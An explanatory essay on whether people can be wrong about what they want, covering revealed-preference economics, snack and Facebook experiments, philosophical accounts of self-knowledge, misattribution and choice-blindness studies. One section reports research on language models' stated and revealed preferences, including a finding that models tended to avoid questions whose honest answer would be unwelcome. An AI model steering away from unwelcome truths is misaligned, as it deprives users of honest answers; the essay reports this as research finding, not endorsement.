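The view offers a way to find out what someone wants now. We can tell them a relevant fact and see whether they still have the desire. Russell's punisher says that he wants to reform the wicked. If he came to believe that prison makes his enemy worse, but still wanted to send him there just as much, reform can't have been all he wanted. The test works best with a single plain fact, because learning it is unlikely to change who he is. But he has to believe the fact, and a man who enjoys punishing people may be hard to convince.

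## Stated and revealed preferences: whether words or choices show what is wanted

Russell's punisher says he wants to reform the wicked, but he keeps choosing punishments that only hurt them. Russell trusted the man's behaviour over his words. Many economists would do the same, though not because they suspect hidden motives. They wanted a theory of what people buy that didn't depend on anything in buyers' minds.

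### Demand without utility

The economists who founded the modern theory of consumer choice in the 1870s explained buying in terms of *utility*, which they understood as a measurable amount of pleasure. As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, critics attacked this reliance on feelings, and in the 1930s economists reduced utility to a ranking. They would say that Annie prefers ham to cheese, but not that ham gives her twice as much pleasure.

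In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that this didn't go far enough. Once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, he wrote, it could explain behaviour only circularly. Saying that Annie bought ham because it gave her more utility explains nothing if our only evidence of the utility is that she bought ham. Samuelson thought the newer theory had a similar problem. If we can't know by introspection how utility behaves, many people will also doubt that introspection reveals how someone would trade one good for another.

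He therefore began with what people buy at given prices and incomes, and assumed only that their purchases are consistent with one another. His main assumption, now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that if a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she won't buy the second when she can afford the first.

Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, puts this in symbols. Let x and y be two different baskets, and suppose that Annie spends her whole budget on x at prices p. The basket x costs p·x, which means each price times each quantity, added up. She could have bought y instead if p·y ≤ p·x. In that case her purchase reveals a preference for x over y, written x S y. The weak axiom is then:

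if x S y, then not y S x.

Suppose ham and cheese sandwiches both cost £2, and Annie spends £12 on four ham and two cheese. Two ham and four cheese would also have cost £12, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more ham. The next month, ham costs £3 and cheese £1, and she spends £10 on two ham and four cheese. This is consistent with the axiom, because her old basket would now cost £14. But if ham had fallen to £1 and cheese had risen to £3, the same purchase would have broken the axiom, because she would have paid £14 when she could have had her old basket for £10.

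Because the weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, it doesn't rule out longer cycles, in which a consumer's purchases rank x above y, y above z, and z above x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a *strong axiom* that rules them out. According to Sakai, economists need this stronger assumption to derive a utility ranking from purchases.

### Why no choice can be a mistake

If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, Annie can't choose the wrong sandwich. She bought ham when she could have bought cheese, so she preferred ham. Breaking the weak axiom of revealed preference doesn't show that she has made a mistake either. Two of her choices conflict, but we can't tell from the axiom which one was wrong, and her tastes may have changed between them.

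On the strict view, a person can still be wrong in what she says she wants. If she ticks ham on the canteen questionnaire but buys cheese every day, her statement about her preference is false. The view can say that the punisher is mistaken about what he wants, but it can't say this about Annie, who said ham and bought ham. Her disappointment doesn't appear in the record of her choices unless it changes what she buys next time. So the view explains only some of the mistakes that Russell thought a theory of desire had to explain.

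The strict view also leaves out whether a person's choices match what he truly prefers. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* describes a revealed preference as an "as if" preference, not necessarily the chooser's true one. A man who always orders the dish he likes least, perhaps as a penance, can satisfy the weak axiom, and an observer would conclude that he likes that dish best. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that we can infer a person's mental preferences from his choices only if we assume that they are identical to the preferences shown in his behaviour.

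Economists have often made that assumption, because they use choices to judge whether people are well off as well as to predict what they will buy. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes the traditional method as observing people's choices and assuming they are perfectly rational. Samuelson's theory avoided claims about the mind. But to conclude that Annie is better off with ham because she bought it, we have to assume that she knew what was good for her.

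### Fruit next week, chocolate today

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how well people's choices agree with one another. They offered employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The employees chose between fruit (an apple or a banana) and junk food (crisps, nuts or one of two chocolate bars), knowing what time of day the snack would come. A week later the researchers returned with plenty of everything and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked each person what they wanted now.

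Some people made the first choice just after lunch, when they were full, and others made it late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers also varied the time of the second visit, which gave them four groups of 50. The table shows how many people in each group chose junk food. The last column is calculated from the percentages who changed their minds.

| First choice | Second choice | Junk food, a week ahead | Junk food, on the day |
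|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 | 46 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 | 44 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 | 41 |
| Full | Full | 13 | 35 |
| All 200 people | | 101 | 166 |

About 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to junk food, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Part of the difference seems to come from what psychologists call an *empathy gap*, the difficulty of imagining how one will feel in a different bodily state. The first two groups both knew their snack would arrive late in the afternoon, but 39 of the people who were already hungry asked for junk food, compared with 27 of those who had just eaten. Present appetite influenced a choice about a time when it would no longer matter. Hungry people didn't ignore the future altogether, since they asked for junk food less often if the snack was due after lunch.

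People who were equally hungry or equally full on both occasions also changed their minds, which the empathy gap doesn't explain. Those who were full both times could predict their appetite by noticing how they felt, yet the number choosing junk food rose from 13 to 35. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to an *immediacy effect*, in which people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately.

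In their example, fruit is worth 25 at first and 200 later, while chocolate is worth 100 at first and 100 later. A person counts any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value. If she chooses on the day, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150. If she chooses in advance, all the benefits are in the future, so fruit is worth half of 225, or 112.5, and chocolate half of 200, or 100. She therefore plans to eat fruit and then takes chocolate, without having a false belief about either.

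The advance choice might also have been an attempt at self-control. People who asked for an apple may have been instructing their future selves more than predicting what they would want. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, because they have it now, but they demand restraint from their future selves that they won't yet practise.

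Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers reminded them they could have any snack they liked. The reminder may also have encouraged some people to switch, though it doesn't explain why nearly all the switches were to junk food.

People expected to receive the snack they named in the first choice, so that choice had consequences, as the second did, and can't be dismissed as mere words. The weak axiom can't settle which choice shows what people wanted, since economists usually treat an apple next week and an apple now as different goods. A person who switched because of the empathy gap had mispredicted what she would want, but one who switched because of the immediacy effect may have been right about her preference both times. The researchers didn't ask anyone an hour later whether they were glad they had eaten the chocolate.

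### What people say they would pay

People's statements about what they want are worse evidence when nothing depends on them. To measure the difference, economists ask some people what they would pay for something and have others actually pay for it. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of 29 such experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average, a tendency known as *hypothetical bias*.

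In 2005 a later analysis by James Murphy and colleagues found a much smaller gap in 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both hypothetical and real values. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay £13.50 for every £10 they actually paid. A few studies with very high ratios pull the mean up, so the median gives a better idea of the usual gap.

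Hypothetical bias is a good reason not to rely on surveys to find out how much people want things. But someone who says she would pay £13.50 for something and then pays £10 does want it. She may have overestimated how much she wanted it, given a generous answer to please the researcher, or remembered when paying that she needed the money for rent. She was wrong about her desire only in the first case, and we can't tell from the size of the gap which case is hers.

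Sometimes what a person says is nearly the only evidence of what they want. Suppose Annie wants her brother's train to have arrived on time. Nothing she buys or chooses could show this. An observer might see her checking her phone, but that would show that she is worried, not what she hopes for, so it is easier to ask her.

### What choices leave out

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, objects that the weak axiom doesn't do what its supporters think it does, because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. Choices don't assert anything, so taking an apple on Monday and refusing one on Tuesday can't contradict each other as two statements can. They conflict only in light of what the person was trying to do.

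*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who takes an apple if two are left in the bowl but takes nothing if only one is left, because he doesn't want to deprive anyone else of it. He could have had an apple or nothing both times, so switching between them breaks the rule behind the weak axiom, but his behaviour is not confused.

A defender of the axiom can say that the guest faced different options, since taking the last apple isn't the same as taking one of two. This is sensible, but we know to describe the options this way only because we understand good manners. If we could redescribe the options whenever someone's choices seemed to conflict, no choices would break the axiom. We have to decide which differences matter to the guest, and we can't do that from his choices alone.

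Sen had made a broader complaint in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977). He says that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual choices. He adds that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage.

The same essay tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. But the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one. Sen calls acting on such a principle *commitment*, and distinguishes it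 from *sympathy*, in which another person's welfare affects one's own. If the first boy had been happier for his friend to have the large apple, he would have been content with the small one.

Politeness is a problem for the action-based theory of desire as well as for revealed preference. If the boy was disposed to take the small apple, then in a sense he wanted to take it. He wanted to behave well more than he wanted the large apple. We might learn this by asking him, but we can't learn it from a single ranking of apples.

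### Correcting choices for error

Choices can also mislead because they depend on beliefs. Fred, from Yudkowsky's example, asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If we assume he knows what is in both boxes, we will conclude that he prefers whatever is in box A.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin describe people taking actions they wouldn't take if they could fully assess the likely consequences. This test for mistakes is close to the informed-self view, but Kőszegi and Rabin still want to infer both the mistake and the preference from people's choices. They argue that this is possible if we add assumptions that the choices don't supply.

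Bets show how this works. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row. A woman would rather have a ticket that pays £9 if the next toss is tails than one that pays £10 if it is heads. If all she wants is the money, and she values each pound equally, then for her

9 × (chance of tails) > 10 × (chance of heads).

She must therefore think the chance of tails is more than 10/19, or about 53%. The real chance is 50%, because earlier tosses don't affect the next one. We can conclude that she wants money and is wrong about coins, and allow for this error when we interpret her other bets.

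This conclusion depends on the assumption that she values a pound equally whichever way the coin lands. If she enjoys winning on tails, she hasn't made a mistake. Watching her place more bets of the same kind wouldn't tell us which explanation is right. We might find the love of tails far-fetched, but we would be basing that judgment on what we know about people in general.

We could test Annie in a similar way. Before she goes to the shop, we could let her choose between winning £5 if she feels settled after the sandwich and winning £5 if she doesn't. If she bets on feeling settled, she will lose, which is good evidence that she was wrong about what the sandwich would do for her. But the bet tests only her expectation, so it can't resolve the dispute between Russell and Wittgenstein about what she wanted.

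Many economists now use findings from psychology to supply the missing assumptions. Rees-Jones (2024) explains in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that this approach keeps the idea that people pursue their aims but allows that they may do so imperfectly. If we can identify the imperfection, we can try to work out what the person would have chosen without it and treat that as her true preference.

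Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this idea in a 2016 paper on what they called *preference purification*. They argued that it assumes each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology around this agent sometimes keeps it from getting what it wants. They saw no good psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

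In one example, cafeteria customers tend to take whichever food is at the front of the display. A customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is there. To find his true preference, we would have to imagine what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. But he may not have reasoned badly. He may know all about calories and sugar and simply feel more like cake when he sees it first. Better reasoning wouldn't remove this feeling, and if we took away every influence of the display, he might have no preference left.

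This objection doesn't apply equally to every error. The traveller who wants to take a train on a closed line has a false belief, and we can point to the closure notice. The woman betting on the coin is wrong about a probability that we can calculate. We can correct both errors without imagining an inner chooser, because each gets in the way of an aim the person already has. The cafeteria customer has no obvious aim that settles whether he should take the cake or the fruit, and neither do many of the people in Amsterdam. To call their chocolate a mistake, we would need a reason to favour what they wanted when they planned the snack over what they wanted when they ate it.

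The economist Douglas Bernheim finds serious difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly. He and Antonio Rangel instead proposed to define what is better for someone by what she chooses. Roughly, one thing is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This avoids any appeal to an inner agent, but it doesn't settle the cases we most wanted to settle. Someone who chooses fruit a week ahead and chocolate on the day has chosen each when the other was available, so the rule doesn't rank them. We could exclude some of her choices as confused, but then we are again deciding what counts as an error.

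### A month without Facebook

An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020, measured a choice, how it affected well-being, and whether experience changed it. In autumn 2018, the researchers asked about 2,700 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The participants had a reason to answer honestly, because their answer could determine whether they got an offer they would accept. The median answer was about $100.

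The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who had asked for less than $102 and paid them $102 to deactivate. The rest formed a control group. Giving up Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised reported well-being by 0.09 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. People who had deactivated also knew less about the news.

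Afterwards, they asked for up to 14% less money than the control group to give up Facebook for another four weeks. Many also continued to use Facebook less once they were free to return.

People seem to have demanded about $100 to give up something that was making them slightly less happy. They may have been wrong about how they would feel without it. The fall in their valuations supports this explanation, because people who learn that they can do without something should ask for less to give it up. But a month away could also have weakened a habit. In that case their desire changed, as the clerk's did while he worked for his promotion, and their first answer may have accurately described what they wanted at the time.

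The valuation fell by only 14%. If people had valued Facebook at $100 only because they falsely believed it made them happy, a month of evidence to the contrary should have reduced that figure by much more. Perhaps people learn slowly from small changes in mood. But they may also have wanted Facebook for the news, or to keep up with friends, whether or not it made them feel better. The experiment also excluded people who asked for more than $102, and they may have had more to lose by giving up Facebook.

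### Language models that have to do what they choose

Researchers have recently applied the same distinction to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These systems readily answer questions about their preferences, and researchers want to know whether the answers match what the systems do.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked several commercial models to accept or reject a general principle, then gave them specific cases. They treated the answer about the principle as a stated preference and the answers about the cases as revealed preferences. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told the model it was controlling a car about to hit five pedestrians and asked whether the car should swerve and hit one person, or two. Small changes in the wording often changed which option a model chose.

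*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the car is imaginary, so the model faces no consequences. An answer about an imaginary car is as hypothetical as an answer about a general principle. Some other questions have a further problem. One asks whether *people* put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose partners. The model then has to play a man called Peter and pick one of two women. The first question is factual, so the model could answer it correctly and have Peter choose differently without being inconsistent.

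Wang and colleagues instead required each of 20 models from ten companies to carry out the tasks it chose. In each trial, a model saw two options, named one on the first line of its reply, and then had to do it. The researchers define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and they take no position on whether the models experience anything.

In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Among tasks that required similar amounts of text, models tended to choose the short version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. A wish to write less can't explain the difference, because it would affect the creative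 tasks just as much.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a public question-and-answer website. To make the rest, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then composed questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly all the models favoured these "leisure" questions over every category of Quora questions. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With everything else equal, such a question would be passed over in about six pairings out of seven.

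The third experiment used work tasks from various occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work and avoid real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models could not have known this when they chose.

Making the models do the work is clearly better than asking them about imaginary cars, but it is less clear that this gives them a stake in the choice. If Annie buys the wrong sandwich, she loses money and has to eat it or go hungry. A model that chooses to sort 160 words has to produce more text, but this is bad for the model only if producing text matters to it in some way. Wang and colleagues say that the choices have real consequences for the models, which is true in the sense that each choice determines what the model does next. That is enough to measure a disposition, but it doesn't show that the model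 is better or worse off for its choice.

The options researchers allow also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and compared the resulting rankings with those inferred from the models' answers to 3,000 written dilemmas. They measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

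When models had to pick a side every time, agreement between their stated and revealed preferences varied widely between models. The researchers then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. But when models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, which left too few firm choices for a reliable ranking. For many models, the correlation dropped to around zero or below.

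The same model can therefore seem to act on its stated values or ignore them, depending on whether it is allowed to decline to choose. The higher figure shows only that models' words and choices tend to agree where the models have given a firm answer. People would probably be similar. If Annie had to tick ham or cheese on a day when she didn't care, we would learn little from her tick about what she would buy. By the standard of Wang and colleagues, the dilemmas are hypothetical too, since the model's answer has no consequences for it or anyone else. But their own experiments also required a choice every time, so they may have recorded preferences where a model would otherwise have said it had none.

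These studies could reveal a mismatch like the punisher's, in which a model says it puts honesty first but repeatedly chooses something else. They measure what a model chooses, not whether the result satisfies it, so they can't reveal a mistake like Annie's. Annie was still restless after she had eaten, and she could say so. The Facebook users filled in questionnaires about their well-being, and a month's experience changed what they would accept. A model under test normally doesn't learn from one trial to the next, so even if a task somehow disappointed it, it wouldn't choose differently next time. To show that a model had wanted the wrong thing, researchers would need evidence of satisfaction that didn't come from its choices, and it isn't clear what that would be.

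## Whether people can misread a want they have now

Nobody would have doubted Annie when she said after her sandwich that she was still restless. Her earlier statement that she wanted ham is harder to interpret. Russell would call it a guess about what would settle her, while Wittgenstein thought that people who can talk don't normally need to guess. Whether she could have been wrong about wanting ham depends partly on how people find out what they want.

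### How people know their own desires

Krista Lawlor's view in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) is close to Russell's. Lawlor describes Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is an order, a question or an answer. She later notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance turns out to be pregnant. She tries telling herself that she wants another child, but it doesn't seem quite right. Then she notices that the child she imagines is always just like the one she has. She concludes that what she really wants is to have her son all over again.

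Katherine is looking for the cause of her feelings and daydreams, and her first explanation is wrong. Lawlor's account therefore allows the error Russell had in mind, mistaking one desire for another. But Lawlor doesn't think people usually have to watch their own behavior to learn what they want, and she doesn't define a desire by what would end it. Katherine has some evidence that she has found the right answer if she feels at ease, or if she stops asking whether she wants a child and starts asking how they could manage it. Neither sign is conclusive, because some people dislike uncertainty so much that they cling to the first answer they think of.

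Annie's evidence was her restlessness and the pleasant thought of ham. A bad night's sleep would explain the restlessness, but not the pleasant thought or the urge to go to the shop. So by Lawlor's method she should probably conclude that she wanted both ham and sleep.

Byrne argues in *Knowing What I Want* that people mostly learn what they want by considering their options, not themselves. If a friend asks whether you want to go to a distant sushi bar or a nearby Indian restaurant, you think about the food, the décor and the journey. Byrne's rule is that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. He says "desirable" rather than "best" because you might be happy to eat at either place, and because you might go to the less awful of two dinners without wanting to go.

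The rule works because people tend to want what they think is desirable, even when they are wrong about it. If the sushi has become terrible since your last visit and you don't know it, you still want to go, and you are right that you do. The rule fails when desire doesn't follow judgement. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride in the sun would be enjoyable, but not wanting to go. He thinks people in this state rarely make the mistake of believing they want to go, because they notice that they intend to stay put even though the sofa has nothing to recommend it. This check is less useful for distant plans. A man who agrees in March to a walking holiday in June may sincerely believe that he wants to go, when he has only judged that it would be good.

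Annie thought a sandwich was desirable, so on Byrne's account she was probably right that she wanted one. If she also wanted a nap, she missed that want because a nap never occurred to her as an option. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, allows for more error about desires connected with pleasure. A hungry diner who reads a menu to find out what she wants may regret her choice later. Her regret could mean that she misread what she wanted, or that she was right about what she wanted but wrong about how it would taste.

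The philosopher Richard Moran thinks people often answer the question of what they want by making up their minds. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes questions we answer by discovering an existing state of mind from questions we answer by reaching a decision. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, gives the example of wondering whether to tell a friend what a reader said about his manuscript, and concluding that one doesn't want to. "The conclusion I reach is my desire", he writes, so there is no further step at which he could misread it.

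Moran accepts that people can have desires they don't know about. As Lawlor explains his view, a man might believe his therapist when she says he wants revenge, though he sees no reason to want it. He would then know about his desire much as he knows about other people's. This could happen to Russell's punisher too. But if someone settles what he wants by weighing reasons, he can fail only by not making up his mind, or by having a desire that doesn't respond to his reasons.

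Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, objects that desires fail to respond to reasons too often for this to work. A person can decide that cycling to work would be better than driving and still want to drive. Moran himself, in a passage Webber quotes, agrees that something can be appealing precisely because it is disgusting. Webber concludes that the person must be asking whether an option attracts her, not whether it is good. But to answer that, a woman thinking of changing jobs must already know how much she wants what a new job would offer. So she can make up her mind only if she has already found out some of her desires in another way.

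Webber's objection seems right about the job, but people do sometimes form a desire when someone asks them a question. Byrne says that in his restaurant example, he had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant before his friend asked. If Annie first came to want ham when she thought of lunch, she had no earlier desire for ham to misread. To find a misreading, we need a case where the desire existed before the person said anything about it.

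### Crediting a feeling to the wrong cause

In 1962 the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tested whether people work out what they are feeling partly from their surroundings. They told about 180 male students that the study was about how a vitamin affected eyesight. Most received adrenaline, which makes the heart pound and the hands shake, and the rest received a placebo. The researchers told some of the adrenaline group what symptoms to expect, told others nothing, and gave others a false list. Each student then waited with an actor who either played about cheerfully or became angry over an intrusive questionnaire.

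Schachter and Singer expected students with unexplained symptoms to take on the actor's mood. They scored mood by subtracting a student's rating of his irritation from his rating of his happiness, each on a scale from 0 to 4. With the cheerful actor, students who had heard nothing about side effects averaged 1.78, and those who knew what adrenaline would do averaged 0.98. This difference seems to support the theory, but the placebo group averaged 1.61, close to the 1.78 of the students with unexplained symptoms.

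Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 The Experiment That Never Happened* (2019) notes that Schachter later called the differences between adrenaline and placebo borderline at best. He and Ladd Wheeler also gave people adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative before a funny film. Observers rated the adrenaline group slightly more amused than the placebo group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. How Emotions Are Made's *Schachter and Singer (1962)* adds that later experiments failed to reproduce the original results.

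Even a clear result would not have shown that the students were wrong about their moods. A student who caught the actor's good mood was cheerful and would have been right to say so, but he was mistaken about why his heart was pounding.

Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron published a more famous test in 1974, and this one did involve something like desire. A woman stopped men on either a high, swaying suspension bridge or a low, solid bridge. She asked them to write a short story, supposedly for a study of creativity, and offered her phone number in case they wanted to know more. Penn State's *Classical Theories of Emotion* reports that 39% of the men on the high bridge and 9% of those on the low bridge called her. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men on the high bridge had mistaken fear for attraction.

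The percentages represent 9 of 23 men on the high bridge and 2 of 22 on the other. If three fewer men in the high-bridge group had called, chance could easily explain the difference. Men who choose to cross a frightening bridge may also be bolder about calling a stranger. Dutton and Aron therefore ran a second study comparing men on the high bridge with men who had already crossed it and had time to calm down. Again, more of the men on the bridge called. But Szczucka reanalysed the data and argues that they don't show strong arousal is enough to increase attraction.

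Later research supports a link between arousal and attraction better than it supports Dutton and Aron's explanation for it. If people feel attracted because they don't realise what has aroused them, the effect should disappear when the cause is obvious. A meta-analysis by Foster and colleagues, *Arousal and Attraction* (1998), found that arousal affected attraction even when people could fairly easily tell where it came from. In *Arousal and Attraction* (1989), Allen, Kenrick and colleagues repeated the frightening part of Dutton and Aron's procedure and drew some participants' attention to what was arousing them. Fear still increased participants' attraction to a stranger. Allen and colleagues suggest that arousal strengthens whatever response a person was already inclined to make. On this explanation, a man on the bridge already found the woman somewhat attractive, and fear strengthened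 that attraction.

Misattribution findings in other areas have also been hard to replicate. An earlier experiment had suggested that people's brains respond less strongly to their mistakes when they attribute the resulting unease to something else. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* describes an exact replication that found neither a weaker brain response nor less anxiety, though according to the paper, the manipulation may need improving.

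Even if Dutton and Aron were right, a man who called a day or two later, when his heart had long stopped pounding, presumably did want to see the woman again, though he was wrong about what had caused his interest in her. If he was also wrong on the bridge when he thought he was attracted to her, the mistake soon produced a real desire, as Russell says such mistakes often do. To show that he had misread a desire, we would have to know what he wanted on the bridge, apart from how he interpreted his racing heart. He most likely wanted to get off the bridge, and he probably knew that he did.

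*Making sense of sensation* separates two questions people ask about a bodily feeling: what caused it and whether it is good or bad for them. Annie correctly judged that her restlessness was unpleasant, but if she took it for hunger when she was tired, she was wrong about its cause. Russell would say she was therefore also wrong about what she desired, but only because he thinks the restlessness was itself the desire, which the experiments can't show.

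### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues came closer to catching people in a mistake about their own preferences. In a 2005 study, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

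People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to at most about 26%. Those who didn't notice explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

The man who cited the earrings was wrong about which face he had picked and why he had picked it. If he still preferred the original face, he also misread a preference he had at that moment. But he may have come to prefer the woman with the earrings as he talked about her, in which case he was right about his present preference.

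In 2014 Johansson and colleagues reported experiments in which people chose between two faces, were sometimes shown the rejected face as if they had chosen it, and later chose between the same faces again. People who hadn't noticed the swap were more likely to pick the face they had at first rejected. This suggests that people who believe they chose something come to like it more, at least when their original preference was weak. So choice blindness, the failure to notice such a swap, may start as a mistake about a past choice but lead to a new preference that the person reports correctly.

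Weak preferences may explain many of the results with faces, since some pairs must have been nearly tied. But when Hall and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a supermarket in 2010, 180 shoppers tasted jam and smelled tea, and detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the researchers exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, or the smell of mango for that of Pernod. It is hard to believe that so many people had no preference between apple and grapefruit. They may have assumed the jar was the right one and paid little attention to the second taste.

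In a 2013 study using photographs of faces, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer guide participants through a detailed recollection of how they had made their choice. Participants then detected about 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without the interview. The interview may have made them more alert, or simply fixed the photograph in their memories. But the result counts against the view that people have no access to their choices and just make up reasons. Often they had a preference but needed time and careful questions to recall it, as Katherine did.

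### Reasons for choosing a poster

If people learn what they want by weighing reasons, as Byrne and Moran think they often do, then asking them for reasons should help. In 1993, Timothy Wilson, who helped introduce the term miswanting, and his colleagues found the opposite. They let 43 students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of impressionist paintings, and others were humorous, such as one of a cat with a funny caption. Before choosing, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about something unrelated.

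About 36% of the students who had analysed their reasons took a humorous poster, compared with about 5% of those who hadn't. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson's explanation is that people can't always say why they like something, so they list whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is beautiful about a painting of water lilies. A student who does this may conclude from her list that she likes the cat best. She may then choose it for her wall and be less happy with it once the effect of the list fades.

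The student may have liked the water lilies all along and misread her own taste because of the reasons she gave. Or writing about the cat may have made her want it for an afternoon. In that case she would have been right about what she wanted when she asked for the cat, and would only have failed to foresee that she would stop liking it. The researchers didn't measure what each student liked before she wrote anything, so we can't tell which happened. The percentages also come from a small number of students. Eight chose a humorous poster after giving reasons, and one did without giving any.

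On either explanation, the study is a problem for the idea that thinking about reasons gives people good knowledge of what they want. Moran could say that the student's conclusion was her desire, since she had made up her mind. But she presumably wanted a poster she would still like in a month, and her reasons were a poor guide to that. Lawlor's method might have worked better. Katherine uses it when she pays attention to what she keeps imagining and how it makes her feel, whether or not she can justify it.

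### Was there a want to misread?

Some psychologists would say that looking for misread desires wrongly assumes the desires already exist. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference only when they need an answer, and that how they construct it depends on the question.

Their main evidence comes from pairs of bets like these, which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used in 1979:

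- Bet A gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- Bet B gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

On average, each bet wins about $3.85. Many people choose A, the safer bet, when offered both. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often name a higher price for B, the riskier one. Grether and Plott suspected that people were answering carelessly because too little was at stake, so they tested the bets with real money. When people chose A, they priced B higher about 70% of the time.

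Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pay most attention to the chance of winning when they choose between bets, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price. These people have no settled ranking of the two bets for either answer to misreport. Similarly, a constructionist could say that at eleven o'clock Annie had no desire for ham or for sleep. On this view, she felt restless, it was nearly lunchtime, and when she asked herself what she wanted, she put together an answer from what was on her mind.

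Charles Taylor, whom Lawlor discusses, holds a similar view. He thinks that the way we interpret our emotions partly determines what they are, and that our desires are closely connected to our emotions. On this view, if Katherine had settled on "I want another child", that might have made it true. Lawlor replies that it doesn't feel that way to Katherine, who thinks there is already a fact about what she wants and that it matters a great deal whether she gets it right. This isn't conclusive, since people could feel that they are discovering something when they are making it up. But Katherine was having her daydreams before she asked herself any question, and anyone who holds Taylor's view needs to explain where they came from.

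The constructionist view is most convincing where people have little experience of the options or hardly care which they get. Few of us have a long-standing view about bets with odds stated in 36ths. But a woman who has wanted tea every morning for twenty years doesn't construct a new preference when her husband asks whether she wants some. And someone who hasn't slept for two days is drawn to anywhere she could lie down, whatever she says she wants.

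To test whether people like Annie misread their desires, researchers would need some sign of what those people want before asking them. They could keep volunteers up late and watch how they react the next morning to unexpected news, such as hearing that the building has a quiet room with beds or that someone has brought free sandwiches. They would then ask some of the volunteers what they wanted, and afterwards give everyone more news about rest and food.

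Suppose a volunteer says that all she wants is a sandwich. If she brightens at the news about the beds but not at the news about the sandwiches, both before and after saying this, she has probably misread a desire she already had. If she reacts only to the beds at first but starts reacting to the sandwiches once she has named them, while others who weren't asked do not, answering gave her a new desire. If she showed no preference beforehand, the constructionist is probably right about her. If she was excited about the sandwiches from the start, perhaps because a bad night had made her hungry, she was right about what she wanted and may have been wrong only about the cause.

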